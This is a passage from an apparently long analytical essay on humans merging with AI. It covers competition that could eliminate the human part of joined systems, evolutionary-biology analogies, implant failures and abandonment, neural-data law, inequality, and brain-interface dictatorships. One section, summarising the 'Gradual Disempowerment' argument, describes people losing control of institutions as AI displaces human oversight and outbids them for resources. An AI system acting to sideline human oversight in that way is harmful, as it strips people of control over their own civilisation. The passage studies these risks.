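Neil Levy replied in "Searle's Wager" that a rule against doing anything that might be fatal would forbid far too much, and that Agar overestimates the chance of death. Agar has since defended his pessimism. How much risk is worth taking depends largely on how much better life as an upload would be. If a woman expects 50 good years in her own body and 500 as an upload, and wants the most good years on average, uploading makes sense if its chance of working is better than one in ten. If she expects only 60 as an upload, the chance has to be better than five in six. People who want to bond because they expect a miserable future for those who don't will accept much longer odds than Agar would.

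The wager also has less force against an implant that leaves the brain whole, because she could turn it off. It applies mainly to the later stages of bonding, when she no longer has a complete brain to go back to.

Agar's other argument would apply even if she survived. He thinks some experiences and achievements have value for people because of the kind of creature humans are, and that a radically enhanced person might stop caring about them. For instance, someone who had trained for years to run a marathon might find it pointless after such an enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate improvements but objects to those that go far beyond human limits.

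Nick Bostrom had already defended the opposite view in his 2008 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", where he argued that becoming far more capable than any human could be good for many people now alive. A child who loves her sandbox can't see the appeal of most adult pleasures, and she is still better off growing up. But a child grows up to join adults who already know and love her, while a radically enhanced woman might outgrow her husband and friends unless they were enhanced too.

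## Would competition keep the human part or drop it?

Competition would probably remove the human part of a joined system once that part hindered the system more than it helped, unless a rule binding all competitors protected it. A bond could therefore work well at first and still not last. Tests of human-AI pairs measure their performance at one moment, but competition can turn a small disadvantage into a large one over many years. Some biological partnerships have become permanent, though in the best-known one the captured partner lost most of its independence.

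### Bostrom's outsourcers

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people who upload their minds and then outsource their mental abilities one by one. Researchers learn to split a mind into modules for particular abilities and to connect modules from different minds. An upload who does her own accounts might see no need to know arithmetic when she can rent a specialist module. She might rent another to put her thoughts into words, and eventually one to examine her goals and run her personal life.

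Some uploads would go on doing these things themselves, as some people grow their own vegetables, but they would be less efficient and would gradually lose out to the rest. Every step could make sense to the person who took it, yet the result might be a rich and technically brilliant society with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom worries that neither the modules nor the large systems built from them would be conscious. He compares them to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for human beings. He doesn't mind if silicon replaces neurons, because he thinks a conscious machine could matter as much as a conscious human.

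In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Friendship, music and jokes helped our ancestors survive and have children, but they may not help anyone compete in the future.

A joined system would start with some human functions already handed to the machine, as when an architect relies on an exocortex to calculate whether a beam will fail.

Bostrom does not predict any of this. He wants to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, and he says there is no strong reason to think that competition favors these outcomes or that it doesn't. His outsourcing scenario depends on several assumptions:

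- **Modules can be separated and standardized.** A math module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a whole human mind. Bostrom sees no good reason to count on this, because human minds may be the best design only for human neurons.
- **The modules that win are not conscious.** If they were, the society would have inhabitants after all, though perhaps very strange ones.
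- **Minds copy themselves and compete freely.** People have fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Bostrom thinks their numbers might double in days, which would drive incomes down until few could afford a hobby.

He also considers whether play or consciousness might survive as a signal of ability, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. He doubts it, because uploads would not need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Even if some extravagant displays survived, they might resemble gang violence more than poetry.

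### A 2 percent disadvantage

A simple calculation shows how competition could remove the human part even if it was only a slight burden. Suppose joined systems and AIs working alone each start with half of the world's resources. The joined systems' share is then:

share after n rounds = rⁿ / (1 + rⁿ)

Here r is the factor by which a joined system grows in one round, divided by the factor for an AI alone. If keeping the human part leaves a joined system 2 percent smaller after each round than it would otherwise have been, r is 0.98. Starting from equal shares, the joined systems have 49.5 percent of the total after one round and about 12 percent after 100.

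| Effect of the human part on growth per round | Share after 50 rounds | Share after 100 rounds | Share after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 2% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Costs 0.5% | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| Adds 1% | 62% | 73% | 88% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. A round is the time a system needs to reinvest what it has earned, which might be a year for a company and much less for software. The penalty for keeping the human part could be far higher than 2 percent if the machine often has to wait for the person. At 10 percent, the joined systems' share would drop below 1 percent in 44 rounds.

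Joined systems could grow richer even as their share of the total fell. If AIs on their own grew by 5 percent a round, joined systems would grow by 2.9 percent, and after 100 rounds they would have about 17 times what they started with. Bostrom distinguishes between losing resources and having a shrinking share of the total. He doubts that weaker competitors could avoid losing resources for long, because stronger ones might steal from them or get governments to pass laws that favor the strong. But he would regard a shrinking share as a disaster too, since the stronger competitors would use up resources that could have gone to lives worth living.

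If the human part adds 1 percent to growth instead of subtracting 2 percent, joined systems end up with 73 percent of the total after 100 rounds, so competition favors keeping the human part. Politics could be a field where the human part helps, if Buterin is right that people are hard to replace there.

The benefit may be temporary, however, as Licklider expected it to be in his own partnership between people and computers. Suppose the human part adds 1 percent each round for 50 rounds, then subtracts 2 percent each round for the next 100 because the machines have improved. The joined systems' share would rise to 62 percent and then fall to 18 percent. At round 50, people would have 50 rounds of evidence that bonding worked, but they couldn't use it to predict the decline.

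### Taxing the more efficient minds

A rule could also protect the human part. Bostrom first considers preventing ruthlessly efficient minds from arising at all, but concludes that this wouldn't work. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up their leisure to get ahead, and others might come to want this as they learned or enhanced themselves. He also mentions a safeguard that might appeal to a person considering a bond: she could give someone she trusts, perhaps a copy of her earlier self, the power to undo changes she would not have approved of beforehand. This might protect her character, but it would not make her more competitive.

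He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize the kinds of mind worth having. People would still outsource the tasks where it helped most, and the tax could be high enough to sustain the subsidized minds. In the example, after each round, the tax would take 1 percent of what the AIs working alone have and give it to the joined systems. Both groups would then grow at the same rate, and the joined systems would keep their half.

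But this tax would move the competition from individuals to countries. A country that imposed it would grow 1 percent less per round than a country with no tax and no joined systems. If the two countries started out equal, the taxing country would have only 27 percent of their combined resources after 100 rounds.

Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton" could make such a rule last. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine. Because it has no outside rivals, it can survive without being as efficient as possible. Individuals probably would not pay for the protection themselves. A million people might all want minds like theirs to exist in the distant future, but each would see that her own contribution made almost no difference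 and would spend the money on something else.

He admits that a singleton might become an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove. Conflict might also lead to safety. If rival groups fought over resources and could bind their members permanently, some people might strike a good bargain with the side that later won, which could then never abandon them. Bonded people might manage this without being the most efficient competitors, but they would need something to offer when they bargained, and they would have to pick the winning side.

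### Partners that became one organism

According to ASBMB's *Mitochondria and the origin of eukaryotes*, a primitive cell called an archaeon swallowed a bacterium more than 1.5 billion years ago and did not digest it. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells. Once the two partners could reproduce only together, a change that seriously harmed one would usually harm both, so natural selection favored pairs that worked well.

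An evolutionary individual is a unit on which selection acts as a whole, as it acts on a bee colony as well as on single bees. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could together become one. In their most extreme case, AI would coordinate people's memory, behavior and decisions, while people provided energy, bodies and reproduction. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists early signs, such as AI's influence on whom people date and what jobs they get, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

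Reliance alone would not let selection act on pairs of people and AIs, because the pairs would also need offspring that resembled them. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out that people depend on each other more than ever for food and technology, but this does not make a society reproduce.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple way for children to inherit an AI along with their parents' genes. A law would require everyone to have an AI device, and parents would have the contents of theirs copied to a new device for each child. No one would have to alter human genes. A family whose AI gave good advice might then have more children, who would inherit the parents' genes and a version of the AI. Rainey thinks this could happen soon and worries that a government or religious group might tamper with what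 children inherited.

He illustrates the effect of such a rule with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put equal mixtures into 60 small wells. Every two days they picked 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds, because they grew slightly faster. When they picked the wells closest to an even mixture, both colors survived.

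The red bacteria were in the same position as the human part of a joined system. They survived because the researchers kept throwing away the wells that had lost them, a stricter rule than any tax.

In a later experiment, reported in *Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators* (2026), researchers gave yeast cells two small loops of DNA that copied themselves. One made the cell glow red and the other green, so cells with both glowed yellow. Yellow cells soon disappeared unless the researchers selected for them, and even with selection they seldom had yellow offspring at first. Over 70 cycles they came to do so reliably, because the two loops had fused with a third that yeast normally carries, and the combination copied itself as a single piece.

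This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants a bond to last, because a partnership that began under an outside rule developed its own way of staying together. If something similar happened with people and AI, a law might need to protect the human part only temporarily.

This could take a long time, however. Seventy human generations of 25 years each would take 1,750 years, and AI changes a great deal within a single generation. Companies might evolve faster. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) imagines a firm that stores its routines, knowledge and ways of deciding in an AI. Copies of the AI could then start new firms and hire new people, and competition would favor the firms that copied themselves most reliably. Such a firm would keep its human part, but Rainey expects it to select and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI.

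### What the mitochondrion lost

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion came to live permanently inside an archaeon and lost most of its genes. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, compared with thousands in a typical free-living bacterium, and cannot live on their own. The nucleus, which came from the archaeon, now controls them. Rainey (2026) warns that people could likewise end up essential but subordinate. Having invented AI would not protect them, because selection would depend on how well the combined system did, not on which part came first.

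Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change need not be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms. That is true of cells, but people, unlike mitochondria, have plans that a loss of autonomy could frustrate, so they could be badly off even as parts of a stable and complex whole.

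A human-AI pair might reproduce as a unit without the person sharing in its thinking. Such a pair would fall well short of what Musk wants, which is for the AI to feel like part of the person. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) distinguishes evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones and asks what more a human-AI pair would need to count as a cognitive individual.

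Some people welcome the prospect anyway. Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* looks forward to human and machine abilities mixing ever more richly, with machines drawing on what only humans can contribute. It expects that contribution to "gradually fade", but adds that people may not care by then.

The comparison with mitochondria has limits. Cells have joined to form many-celled creatures dozens of times, but the merger that produced complex cells has happened only once in more than three billion years, according to Nautilus' *The Unique Merger That Made You and Ewe and Yew*. Other such mergers may have begun and left no descendants, so one success is weak evidence that partnerships usually last. Rainey and Hochberg also acknowledge that the two microbes had evolved separately, whereas AI is a human invention, more like farming or language.

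Even a captured partner can be lost. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla that has no mitochondria at all, although its ancestors had them. Those ancestors had acquired bacterial genes that did the one job the cell still needed its mitochondria for.

People would face the same risk if machines learned to do whatever people had been kept for. In Rainey and Hochberg's division of labor, humans provide energy, bodies and reproduction. AI-run power stations and robot factories could provide all three, and the biological case would then be much like Bostrom's.

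### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilization even if no AI tried to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

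In their example, a customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay because she earns money too. In the United States, labor has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI did the work, most of that pay would no longer reach workers unless governments redistributed it, and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted to buy. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say.

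Competition would drive the change, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind one that let AI decide. The successful company could then spend its profits lobbying against rules that protect human workers. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay well off in absolute terms while their influence shrank, as in the example where joined systems grew 17 times richer. In a worse version, AIs would outbid people for land and energy. This could happen in the example too, because the AIs working alone would have grown more than 130 times richer over the same period.

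Institutions already look after many people whose labor they don't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and they have children and grandchildren who work now. Their treatment shows that a society that depends on human labor can be generous to people who no longer provide it, though it is weaker evidence of how people would be treated in a society where almost nobody works.

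*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong if the losses become visible early, since voters who were losing their jobs might force a halt while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that economic power brings political power, so resistance would get harder the longer people waited. Neither side can test its view on a past case, because no earlier technology has replaced people across nearly all kinds of mental work.

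### Would bonded people be exempt?

Bonded people would avoid becoming obsolete only if institutions needed their brains as well as their machines. Suppose a bonded accountant does work worth $1,000 a day, and the same AI alone does work worth $980. Her firm has reason to pay only $20 a day for her part. If the AI alone reaches $1,000, the firm has no reason to pay for her part.

She would earn much more if she owned the AI, because she could then collect most of the $1,000. But she would earn it as the machine's owner, and an owner with no implant could earn the same. Shares in AI companies might therefore protect a person's income as well as bonding with an AI would, as long as the state enforced her property rights.

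Bonding might help more with the influence people exercise on purpose. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labor to become too fast and complex for humans to oversee. If an implant let a person follow more of it, bonded voters and officials could notice earlier when an institution had stopped serving people, though they would still need the power to act.

The expectation that AIs alone will overtake joined systems could undermine bonding before they do. Kulveit and colleagues predict that once a job looks likely to be automated, companies and workers will stop investing in the human skills it requires, which makes automation come sooner. The same reasoning applies to implants. A company that expects AIs alone to overtake joined systems in ten years has little reason to pay for its employees' brain surgery now.

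## What are the dangers of the transition?

The dangers that have already harmed people are medical and commercial. Operations go wrong, devices fail, electrical stimulation changes people's moods, and companies stop supporting implants that users rely on. The larger dangers, such as a permanent upper class of enhanced people or a dictatorship that reads its citizens' minds, are projections that assume much better devices than any now in use. Lawmakers have dealt mainly with the data that devices take from the brain, and much less with the signals that devices send into it.

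### Surgery and device failure

Putting an implant in the brain can cause infection or bleeding, and the hardware can fail later, as the 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* points out. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person would take them for a smaller benefit and has more to lose.

Some problems also take years to appear. The Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people limited sight, went into 30 people in its first trial. *Visual Neurorestoration*, a 2025 review, reports that 30 percent had a serious complication after an average of about a year and a half with the device. *An update on visual prosthesis* puts the figure at 40 percent after five years, with 24 serious complications among 12 people. The complications included low pressure in the eye and erosion of the membrane that covers it, and doctors could treat many of them.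 An eye implant tells us little about how often brain implants cause harm, but Neuralink's speech trial measures harm over only 12 months, so it could miss problems that appear later.

Noland Arbaugh's Neuralink implant partly failed within weeks of his operation, when most of the fine threads that connect it to his brain slipped out of place. His control of a computer cursor got worse until the company changed its software to make better use of the remaining threads. A similar failure in an exocortex might leave its user unable to notice what was missing.

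### Second Sight's retinal implants

Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her Argus II, an implant in her left eye, beeped and switched off. She lost the patches of light and dark it had shown her for four years, according to Science Friday, which drew on an account in IEEE Spectrum. The maker, Second Sight, later stopped supporting the device.

The Argus II sent images from a camera on a pair of glasses to 60 electrodes on the retina. Its users saw only simple black-and-white shapes, but one user could make out the stripes of a crosswalk and the form of a singer on stage. Powell and Zhou (2026), in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, consider it a scientific success that failed as a business. Second Sight designed it for a rare form of blindness because US regulators ask for less evidence when a disease is rare. This saved the company millions of dollars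 but left it with few customers. The company hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years of approval, but had reached about 350 after nearly a decade.

Those patients brought in about $32 million, or roughly $91,000 each. Investors and grant-makers had put in nearly $300 million, more than $850,000 per patient. Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019 and paused all technical support in 2020. Through a merger it became part of Cortigent, which is developing a visual implant for the brain.

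Powell and Zhou recommend that companies first sell something that needs no surgery, as Onward Medical has done with a device that stimulates the spinal cord through the skin. A company with a steady income is less likely to abandon its patients, though it still could. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, compares abandoned implants to other "smart" products that stop working when the maker loses interest, and asks what a company owes people when its device has become part of them.

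Doctors have only recently agreed on what counts as abandonment. Michael Okun's group searched 734 articles and found seven that dealt with the question, according to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2025). The group then helped write a definition of abandonment that includes failing to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labeled lifetime. That would protect someone with a bonded mind only briefly. Studies have found that the Argus II works for about five years, and a woman who bonded at 30 might need support for another 50 years.

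Losing an implant can also feel like losing part of oneself. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that read her brain activity and warned her of seizures. She told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that she and the device had become one. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the implant, but surgeons removed it. She grieved for it, even though it did far less than an exocortex would. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, a developer describes similar shock and loss in a paralyzed trial participant who had to give up a brain-controlled exoskeleton when the trial ended. Some developers now write continued access into their trial plans. Another considered continued access a grey area, since participants hear many times that they may not benefit.

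### Paying for part of one's own mind

A company whose implant did part of a person's thinking would have unusual power over that person. No such implant exists yet, but suppose an exocortex raised an engineer's income from $80,000 to $200,000 a year. The company could charge her almost $120,000 a year, and she would still be better off keeping it. After ten years, she might have forgotten so much that she could earn only $50,000 without it, and the company could charge almost $150,000.

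Competition would normally keep the price of a brain implant down. But switching to another device might require another operation, and whatever the user had stored in the first might not work in the second. She would be worse off than someone whose software company raises its prices, since that person can at least think clearly about whether to cancel.

A company could also change how she thinks. An update might make her slightly more willing to take risks, or make the company's products come to mind first, without the AI intending either effect. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that makers of medical implants keep a record of every update to the software that reads or stimulates the brain, let independent experts check it, and be able to restore an earlier version. This rule is sensible, but it would help most with faults that the user or her doctor can see. If an update changed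 what she wanted, she might see no reason to restore the earlier version.

### Attacks on implants

Researchers have successfully attacked brain implants in laboratories, but there is no well-documented case of a criminal attacking a patient's implant. In 2018 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium worked out how a commercially available neurostimulator communicated with the device doctors use to program it. They found that an attacker at close range could imitate that device and send commands to the neurostimulator. Security researchers call taking over a brain implant "brainjacking".

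Devices that only read from the brain can leak information too. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues used a cheap headset to record volunteers' brain activity while showing them pictures of things such as bank cards and numbers. A familiar picture tends to produce a different response from an unfamiliar one. The recordings made it somewhat easier to guess private facts, such as a volunteer's bank, but fell far short of revealing them.

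Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, lists more serious attacks that other researchers have foreseen, including blackmail, control of a person's movements, and signals that cause pain or desire. These attacks are still projections for anyone outside a hospital or laboratory, although doctors can already produce some of the same effects by stimulating the brain.

Since 2023, companies that want US approval for a connected medical device have had to show how they will find and fix security flaws. But if a company goes out of business, there may be nobody left to fix flaws in its implants, and an owner can't throw an implant away as she would an old phone.

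### Changes in mood and personality

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes well below the surface of the brain, usually to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. It has helped many thousands of people, and it is also the best evidence of how sending signals into the brain can affect someone's feelings.

In 1999 French doctors described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who had no history of depression. When they switched on one of the electrodes in her brain, she began to cry within seconds and said that she no longer wanted to live. The feeling went away less than 90 seconds after they switched it off. The contact they had switched on was only about two millimeters from one that relieved her symptoms without making her sad.

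Stimulation can also change what people like. Dutch doctors reported in 2014 that a man they were treating for obsessive-compulsive disorder had developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash, whom he had hardly listened to before. When his stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favorites. The change was harmless and he enjoyed it, but neither he nor his doctors had chosen it.

Another Dutch case shows how such changes complicate consent. A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease could move about when his stimulator was on, but it made him manic and he ran up large debts. When it was off, he was calm but bedridden. His doctors judged him competent to decide only when it was off. In that state, he chose to have it turned on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

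These cases leave little doubt that stimulation can change a person's mood and tastes while it is on. The evidence for deeper, lasting changes of personality is weaker. Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the research in 2018 and found that many papers discussed such changes but few had collected evidence from patients. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also alter someone's character, and patients often take less of the drugs after surgery, so doctors can't always tell whether the stimulation caused a change in personality.

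Bonding would probably carry a greater risk. These doctors were trying to treat a disorder with a few electrodes, and they could compare the patient to how he had been before. An exocortex would exchange signals with many parts of the brain, and its purpose would be to change how a person thinks, so her doctors would have trouble telling side effects from the intended benefit. Whether she would still be the same person is partly a philosophical question, but her family might notice a practical difference well before that question is settled.

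### What the law protects

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, soon tested it. He bought a headset from the US company Emotiv that records brain signals through the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings on its own servers, and he could not export them without a paid license. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. Emotiv had argued that it could use the recordings for research once it had removed his name, but the court held that it needed his express consent.

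US states have mostly added brain data to existing privacy laws:

| Rule | Year adopted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | 2021 | Brain activity, information from it, and mental integrity |
| Colorado | 2024 | Neural data that a company uses to identify someone |
| California | 2024 | Data from measuring the brain or other nerves |
| Montana | 2025 | Data that neurotechnology collects from the nervous system |
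| Connecticut | 2025 | Data from measuring the brain or spinal cord |
| UNESCO's recommendation | 2025 | Neurotechnology in general, without legal force |

Connecticut's rule, which was set to take effect on July 1, 2026, requires companies to get consent before they use neural data. Each state's wording affects which companies its rule covers. In Colorado, for example, a headset maker that never used its recordings to identify anyone could argue that the rule did not apply. The state laws also mostly exclude medical records that federal health privacy law already covers, so they apply more to consumer headsets than to the implants now in trials.

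UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against using the technology on children except as treatment, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. Governments are free to ignore it, though it may influence the laws they write.

The US state rules on neural data apply when a company measures something. Suppose an implant makes its user feel slightly happier whenever she sees a certain brand of car. It could do this without sending the company any data, and then those rules would hardly apply. Regulators would check that the implant was safe before it went on sale, but they might not ask who benefited from each small change in her mood.

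Chile's protection of mental integrity is broad enough to include writing to the brain, but Girardi's case concerned a headset that only reads brain activity. The European Union's AI Act bans AI that causes significant harm by distorting a person's behavior through techniques she isn't aware of, and its preamble mentions interfaces between machines and brains. The ban comes closest to covering the happy car buyer, but she would have to show significant harm, which would be difficult if the company had changed her tastes gradually and she liked the result.

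Most of these rules also rely on consent, and a device that writes to the brain can affect the person giving that consent. The Dutch patient's doctors could switch off his stimulator and ask him what he wanted. But a woman whose exocortex had taken over some of her reasoning might be less able to decide with it off.

Better design could fill some of the gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Top of Mind Data Protection Recommendations for Brain-Computer Interfaces* includes an on/off control for users and limits on the purposes for which companies may use their data. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a Stanford system that decodes a person's inner speech only after she silently thinks the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". A password like this works well when a device only reads from the brain, but if the device also writes to it, the password protects her only as long as the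 device can't make her want to think it.

### Would only the rich merge?

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, published in The Nation in July 2026, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that ordinary people would never get the chance to merge. Torres writes that the "digital afterlife is not for the 99.9 percent" and that the technology billionaires who want to upload their minds would keep everyone else out of the cloud, just as they already live in gated communities and own bunkers.

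Torres's claim is about what certain rich people want, mainly from uploads, and the article offers no evidence about prices or policy. A company that sells implants would usually make more money from a hundred million customers than from a thousand, and Musk has said that he wants billions of people to have AI extensions. Torres raises a stronger concern in asking who would own the computers that digital minds run on. A few companies could decide the terms of the merge even if everyone had access to it.

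A 2026 paper in *Science China Information Sciences* gives a more economic reason to expect inequality. According to the Russian news site Rambler, it argues that scarce resources and supply chains will determine who controls the technology. If only wealthy people can afford advanced help with thinking, inequality will extend from income to mental and physical ability, which the paper calls "biological-technological stratification". It recommends introducing oversight in stages, based on technological milestones rather than dates. For example, once AI forms a working loop with the body or nerves, users should have the right to disconnect at any time. A later stage would involve international oversight, drawing on the experience of the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

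The usual reply is that new technology starts out expensive and becomes cheap. Mobile phones were once for executives and are now common in very poor countries. Reading a person's genome cost almost $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. Early customers also pay for development and put up with the worst versions, so people who wait may get a better product for less.

Implants have followed this pattern less closely, because much of the cost is for people's time. In the United States the Argus II cost about $150,000, with surgery and rehabilitation adding another $350,000. If Second Sight had given the device away, the total would have fallen by only 30 percent. US regulators approved the first cochlear implant in 1984, and most people who could benefit from one still don't have it. Governments can make prices fall faster, though. In late 2024 China's national purchasing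 scheme reduced the price of a cochlear implant from more than 200,000 yuan to about 50,000. Surgical robots, or devices that need no surgery, could reduce the other costs.

Even if the price of bonding fell quickly, many people might have to wait years to afford it. If it cost $500,000 at first and the price halved every two years, it would take about 13 years to reach $5,000. A wait that long for a phone would be unfair but tolerable. A wait for bonding would matter much more if early adopters could use their advantage to buy the best companies, write the rules for everyone else and pay for their own next upgrade. Advocates who expect a singularity should worry most about this, since they think a few years could decide who holds power permanently. If AI progresses slowly, latecomers would have time to catch up.

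### Pressure to connect

People might get implants they don't want because they are afraid of losing their jobs. Suppose two lawyers are competing for a promotion worth $100,000 to each, and an implant costs $20,000, including an allowance for risk. With no implants, each has an even chance. If only one gets an implant, her chance rises to 90 percent, which is worth $40,000 to her, so she has good reason to get one. Her rival then has the same reason to follow. Once both have implants, each has an even chance again and is $20,000 worse off.

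The example of the two lawyers leaves out any benefit to their clients. If the implants made both lawyers much better at their work, the operations might be worthwhile for society even if neither lawyer gained an advantage over the other. The pressure does the most harm where people mainly compete for position, as they do for admission to a famous university.

Milder forms of this pressure already exist. No employer requires a brain implant, but some mining companies have their truck drivers wear caps that estimate fatigue from brain signals, which may well prevent accidents. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that employers, insurers or states could introduce monitoring for safety or productivity and gradually get people used to it.

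Several US states, including Wisconsin and California, already forbid employers from forcing workers to get microchip implants. A similar law for brain implants would be easy to write, but it would not help the lawyers, because nobody forced them to get implants. To protect them, the law would have to stop the firm from rewarding the better work that an implant made possible. Few firms would accept that, and their clients might take their business to another country.

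Ordinary life could also become difficult for people who refuse an implant. Nobody has to own a smartphone, but someone without one may struggle to park a car or use a bank whose branches have closed. If most people could understand a contract in seconds, a court or hospital might stop allowing time for anyone to read. Some people would have to refuse because their health made surgery too dangerous. A government could require essential services to remain usable without an implant, as many now require wheelchair ramps. Such a rule would do more to protect people's daily lives than their careers.

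The Nation quotes Kurzweil's forecast that those who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate." That is a reason to settle the rights of people who refuse before they become a minority.

### Authoritarian states

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argued that brain interfaces could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators are vulnerable to people who hide their opposition until they have a chance to act. An implant that read thoughts could expose them, and one that altered brain activity could punish a rebellious thought with pain or make loyalty feel good. A government with such implants would no longer need to frighten its citizens or keep them prosperous, and nuclear weapons could protect it from invasion.

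In the 2021 version of the argument, Rafferty adds that this would affect free countries too. At present, countries can change from democracy to dictatorship or the other way around. If they could only change to dictatorship, every country would eventually be one.

A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether dictatorships are permanent. Suppose 10 percent of free countries fall to dictatorship each generation. If 10 percent of dictatorships also become free each generation, about half of all countries will be free in the long run. If no dictatorship ever ends and all countries start out free, 35 percent will still be free after ten generations and less than 1 percent after 50. If even 1 percent of dictatorships end each generation, the share of free countries will settle at about 9 percent. That would still be a terrible world, but people could recover from it.

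Such a dictatorship may have weaknesses. Rafferty expects interfaces to detect dissent "without fail", but a scanner-based decoder that researchers tested in 2023 needed long training on each person and stopped working when people deliberately thought about something else. Better devices may overcome these limits, but they would still make mistakes. If one person in a thousand is a dissident and a device classifies 99 percent of people correctly, it will flag about ten loyal citizens for every real dissident. A cruel government might not care, though it would be punishing many of its own supporters.

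A dictatorship would also have to operate on everyone, which would take 27 years in a country of 10 million people, even at 1,000 operations a day. Whoever ran the system could use its signals to make the dictator's guards loyal to someone else, so rivals within the government would have a strong reason to fight over it.

Rafferty suggests several defenses, none of them reliable. Countries could ban interfaces that have no medical purpose, much as they have banned land mines and chemical weapons, but the materials are ordinary and the knowledge would spread with every product sold. Companies could develop devices that only read the brain, from outside the skull, but their success might make people want the more powerful kind. An electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack could disable a dictator's implants, but it could also disable those of free people, some of whom might by then depend on them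 to think.

Governments also tend to suspend inconvenient protections in a crisis, as Rafferty points out. This is a particular problem for a democracy whose citizens have bonded by choice. A dictator who came to power there would not have to operate on anyone, because most people would already have the implants.

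## Are merging and being outpaced the only choices?

People have choices besides merging with AI and being outpaced by it. They could decide not to build superhuman AI, or to build it slowly. They could also live well without keeping up, split into merged and unmerged populations, or get better at making decisions without implants. All of these would be hard to achieve, but so would bonding, and several would make bonding safer or allow more time for it.

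### Chalmers's four options

In 2010 David Chalmers described four possible outcomes for humans in a world with AI more intelligent than any of them. Humans could go extinct. They could survive in isolation, with little or nothing to do with the AIs, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. They could share a world with the AIs and interact with them as inferiors. Or they could integrate by becoming superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by moving their minds to computers and enhancing them there.

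Chalmers favors integration mostly because he dislikes the other options. Extinction is bad for the people who die. He compares isolation to a culture that shuts itself off and ignores progress elsewhere. Inferiority may not work, because the AIs would run enormously faster than people, and he thinks it would make human lives much less significant. He concedes inferiority might be more attractive if the AIs valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be their peer.

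Ruling out the other outcomes can show which one to hope for, but not whether engineers can achieve it. The ranking also depends partly on personal preference. Someone who minds inferiority less than Chalmers does, and who thinks integration might kill her, could reasonably rank comfortable inferiority first.

His list also assumes that people have already created such AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell questions that starting point in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), remarking that if people need brain surgery to survive a threat from their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake earlier. This is a good reason for governments to examine earlier decisions, but it is less help to someone who had no part in them and still has to choose whether to get an implant.

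### Halting AI development

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI everywhere. In their 2025 book, they propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI methods should be illegal. Countries that agreed to these rules would have to be willing to enforce them against countries that didn't, by destroying data centers if necessary.

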